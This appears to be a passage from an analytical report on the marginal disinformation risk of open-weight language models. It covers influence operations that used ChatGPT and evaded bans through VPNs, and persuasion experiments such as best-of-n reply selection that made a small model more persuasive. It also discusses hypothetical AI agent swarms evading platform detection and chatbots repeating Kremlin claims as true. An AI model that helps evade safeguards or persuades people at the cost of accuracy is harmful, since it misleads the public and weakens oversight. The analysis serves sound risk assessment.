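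How much a campaign saves depends heavily on the share of its budget spent on writing. In the worked example, using the open model cuts the cost of writing by 55% compared with writing by hand. That makes the whole campaign 11% cheaper if writing takes up 20% of the budget, but less than 3% cheaper if it takes up 5%. Musser also keeps the number of posts fixed, so we can't tell from his model whether propagandists would keep the savings or spend them on a bigger campaign, and only a bigger campaign would do the public more harm.

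CopyCop's writing is hard to separate from its distribution, though, because its machine-written articles are part of how it distributes stories. By June 2024 its sites had more than 1,000 author profiles. Recorded Future describes the journalists as fake and the use of AI as extensive. A language model can make sites like these much cheaper to build. Musser notes another saving. Investigators often identify fake accounts by their copied text and clumsy translations, and a model removes both clues by writing each post afresh in fluent English. An assessor who counts only the writers' wages would miss these savings.

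## Judging reach, persuasion and defences

Making disinformation cheaper to write does the public more harm only if the extra text reaches people, affects them and gets past the defences. The 2023 policy brief called dissemination the bottleneck, which implies that most of the extra text will not do this.

### The case for a bottleneck

Social media platforms decide which posts people see, so a propagandist who publishes ten times as many posts does not get ten times as many readers. The audience for false content is also limited, and many of those who seek it out already agree with it. Whether a person or a model wrote the text, platforms can catch fake accounts by their behaviour, for example when hundreds of them push the same story at once.

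Russia's Twitter campaign around the 2016 US election fits this pattern. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) cite research that found 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Internet Research Agency's posts, and that detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They don't conclude that the campaign failed, because it also aimed to spread distrust. They also don't think it is a good guide to future campaigns, because its reliance on human staff limited how fast it could work and adapt.

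### Reach

Some of the best recent evidence on reach comes from OpenAI, a closed developer. Its report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. OpenAI had banned the accounts behind both.

The Russian operation worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, it ran a fake research centre whose local employees wrote much of its material and apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators, who used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors, said they had tricked schools in Peru into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament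 responded publicly.

OpenAI put this operation in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, the highest rating it had given. But an operation can get a high rating because one politician reacted to it, even if it changed few people's minds. OpenAI also warned that the operators had claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

The Iranian operation is more useful for testing the bottleneck claim because the same operators tried two ways of reaching people. They invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, and they also generated batches of social media comments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments, which drew little engagement, Category 2. ChatGPT made both kinds of text easy to produce,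 but only the articles had editors who put them in front of an existing audience. OpenAI sees the same pattern across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. Those that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts.

This supports the bottleneck claim, though better writing seems to have helped the operators get past editors. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, says that AI gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that they would have struggled to produce it a few years ago. So the quality of the text can affect its reach even where the quantity does not.

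An open model could probably have polished the articles too, and it would have given the operators more secrecy. By using ChatGPT, they left OpenAI a record that included their own progress reports, which Linvill thinks helped to get the Russians caught. But the monitoring was slow, as the earliest Iranian article that OpenAI found dates from July 2025, fifteen months before the announcement. OpenAI also bars users in Russia, but the Russian operators got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

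Some propagandists do not seem to value the secrecy of open models much. PC Gamer reports that a Chinese operation used ChatGPT to stir up opposition to American data centres, although anyone can download capable models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba. OpenAI could not say why the operation chose ChatGPT. It rated the operation Category 1, with no sign that it spread beyond one platform. OpenAI sees only the propagandists who use its service.

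CopyCop, the Russian network that appears to run its own open model, has done much better. In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren discuss their study of 11 false stories the network planted about President Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance. Each story involved a word that people had almost never used alongside his name, such as "Cartier". Linvill and Warren measured what share of the posts on X that mentioned Zelenskyy also contained that word, before and after the story appeared. In the week after its release, a story averaged about 8% of the posts on X that mentioned him.

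That is a large share for an invented story, and it counts against the idea that false content always reaches only a small audience. But such a count includes posts that mock or debunk the story, and the 11 stories were unusually well documented, so they may be among the network's more successful ones. The study also did not measure what the network's open model contributed.

Researchers broadly agree that AI has increased the output of influence campaigns. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report from the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) find that campaigns have become faster and larger, whereas many researchers had expected them to become more sophisticated. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) judges that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain.

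### Persuasion

*Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) examined DCWeekly, a Russian-linked outlet that posed as an American news site, before and after it adopted AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the researchers analysed nearly 23,000 articles and found that the site's output doubled once its operators began using AI tools. The range of topics also widened. In a survey experiment, people rated articles from both periods, and the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

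After DCWeekly began using AI, it published more articles, and they were no less persuasive. The operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as their budget, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule that out. Every article in the survey was also guaranteed a reader, whereas an article online may go unread. Because the comparison is with the same site before it used AI, it does not show whether an open model would have served the operators better than a closed one.

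Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, address that question more directly. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 open and closed models, most of which were instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

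A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. Narayanan and Kapoor had worried about personalised conversation, and this evidence suggests that most of the danger comes from the conversation rather than the personalisation.

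Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) had raised the possibility that propagandists could adapt a smaller model for this purpose. The researchers paired Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, with a second model that predicted how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn the small model produced at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

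A small open model tuned to persuade can therefore match a large closed one, though not the best closed models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 points in another of the experiments without special tuning. The small model also relied on a closed one, because the researchers built the scoring model from GPT-4o, using more than 56,000 conversations. A propagandist who wanted to avoid closed models would have to build a scoring model from an open one and find the conversations to train it on.

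More surprisingly, the researchers found no significant gain in persuasion when they trained Llama on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. Choosing among candidate replies did help, but that does not require access to the weights. The researchers used the same method with closed models and gained 0.6 points on average. On this evidence, an open model's advantage for persuasion is that nobody monitors its use, and access to the weights adds little.

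Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which would worry most users but might not bother a propagandist.

These effects come from people whom researchers paid to take part. They had to stay for only two exchanges but averaged seven, so they evidently did not find the conversations a chore. Even so, a propagandist first has to get someone to start talking. A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population is

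average shift = share who talk × shift per person × share that lasts

If 1% of a population talks to a bot that shifts opinions by 9 points, and 40% of the effect lasts a month, the average shift across the population after a month is 0.01 × 9 × 0.4 = 0.036 points. Improving the bot from 6 points to 9 raises that average by half, while getting twice as many people to talk to it doubles it. In this sense, dissemination remains the bottleneck even for a very persuasive model.

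Laboratory results have since become stronger. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026). Across nearly 20,000 conversations, AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In experiments before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, conversations with AI had several times the effect of typical political advertisements. Yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also thinks the ability may be hard to turn into real influence.

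Tadepalli's gap between the laboratory and the field is real, but some of it may exist because field effects are hard to measure. Real influence campaigns have no control group, and outsiders can't observe private conversations. The 8% figure for the Zelenskyy stories also suggests that researchers who look only for changed minds could miss what some propagandists want. Linvill believes that CopyCop aims to change what people talk about, partly because politicians may mistake the talk for public opinion.

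### Agents that run their own accounts

Schroeder and colleagues pose a more serious challenge to the bottleneck claim by arguing that AI could take over dissemination as well as writing. They describe swarms of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human oversight.

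Each of these abilities would weaken part of the case for a bottleneck. Platforms look for accounts that behave too much alike, but a swarm could give each account its own habits. Agents could join a community and win followers over months, so they would depend less on a single post going viral. Many seemingly independent accounts can also make a view look popular, which may influence people more than any argument would.

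Schroeder and colleagues say these harms are conditional and that platform design and public scepticism could limit them. Their examples of AI in recent elections are deepfakes and fabricated news outlets, which fall well short of a swarm. OpenAI's two October cases look old-fashioned by comparison, and the company said they closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

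If swarms work, the difference between open and closed models will matter more than it does for articles. If thousands of agents posted day and night through a closed service, the developer would have many chances to notice them and could stop many at once with a ban. With open weights, the operator runs the agents privately, and platforms have to find them without the developer's help. But the agents still need accounts, and platforms can remove very large networks, as X recently did with one of 200,000 accounts.

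### Reaching readers through chatbots

Propaganda can also reach people who never see the original if a chatbot finds it in a web search and repeats it. The Global Disinformation Index, a group that assesses online disinformation risks, tested this in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%.

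When Claude repeated a claim, it flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time, compared with 20% for Mistral. Claude presented the claim as true 28% of the time and Mistral 48%, or about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of all Mistral's. The models were also inconsistent. Mistral was asked eight times whether Russia had taken a certain Ukrainian town, which it had not, and its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

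GDI chose questions that mainstream outlets had not covered, so that a search would return little except the propaganda. Its figures therefore describe a weak spot and do not show how often chatbots mislead people in general. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) says only that language models "occasionally" link to material from foreign operations.

Outside tests, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools have repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video had appeared the day after early voting began. Searches about a new lie may at first return only the lie itself, even in a race that reporters follow closely.

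This route weakens the claim that platforms control reach, because the propagandist can skip social media. It is less clear that open models contribute much. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network that copies the same articles across hundreds of sites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them. Copying articles does not take a language model. Where no one else has covered a subject, a handful of pages may be enough. The false claim about the Ukrainian town came from Russia's defence ministry through state media. The ease of rewriting articles with a language model would matter more if chatbot developers learned to discount copies.

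### Which defences open weights escape

Refusals and account bans stop working when a propagandist runs an open model. How much protection the public loses depends on how well those measures worked before.

Refusals have been a weak defence. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports significant flaws in the safeguards of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center for Justice tested. Better safeguards could not catch everything either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity the company sees in a grey zone that includes translating text and creating websites.

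Bans do more, but they rarely end an operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russia-origin campaign that was back a year after the company exposed it in 2024, and was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. Monitoring may help more through the warnings it makes possible than through bans. OpenAI shared information on both of its October cases with the authorities.

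Platform moderation still works against text from open models, but its strength varies by platform. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* quotes researchers who found that Bluesky had suspended 65% of one operation's fake accounts, while X had taken "minimal action". Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that platforms earn money from. They want regulators to require continuous monitoring for coordinated behaviour, with public audits, and suggest that app stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that refuse. They also propose filters that warn users about posts likely to come from a swarm. Open models would be well suited to these filters, which could run on users' own devices to protect their privacy. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, however, and warn that governments could abuse such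 rules.

Chatbot developers can exclude known propaganda sites from search results, whether people or language models wrote the text on them. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Such sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, and the sample was too small to detect a modest improvement. Developers also have to update the list as new sites appear, and language models make those sites cheaper to fill with text.

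Journalists, researchers and governments can expose an operation whichever model it uses. Some of the Russian falsehoods in Latin America spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, and one outlet that had published the invented Iranian journalists took down their author pages. But exposure can backfire. The operation that Bluesky and X handled differently emails its own fakes to fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. Exposing operations also takes people, and Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the US government was cutting back its efforts to debunk influence campaigns and warn the public about them.

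### Assumptions to state

Under the framework's sixth step, an estimate of marginal risk for disinformation should state at least:

- what counts as harm, since a campaign that changes no minds may still take over a conversation or damage trust
- how much of the effect in paid experiments the assessor expects to find among people who did not volunteer to be persuaded
- which platforms the campaign would use, since some moderate far more than others
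- how many people get their news from chatbots, and how well those chatbots handle subjects with little coverage
- whether AI agents can yet run convincing accounts for months without much human help

The assessor must also say how many operations they think have gone undetected, especially among those that use open models. Suppose 40 operations use closed models and 40 use open ones. If investigators find 20 of the closed-model operations, thanks partly to developers' logs, but only 4 of the open-model ones, propagandists will seem to prefer closed models by five to one.

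Operations that reach millions of people are harder to miss, so undiscovered operations are probably smaller on average. But people can notice a false story without tracing it to its source, and some influence work is covert. In another of its cases, OpenAI rated the public side of an operation at the low end of Category 2 and found too little evidence to judge the covert side.
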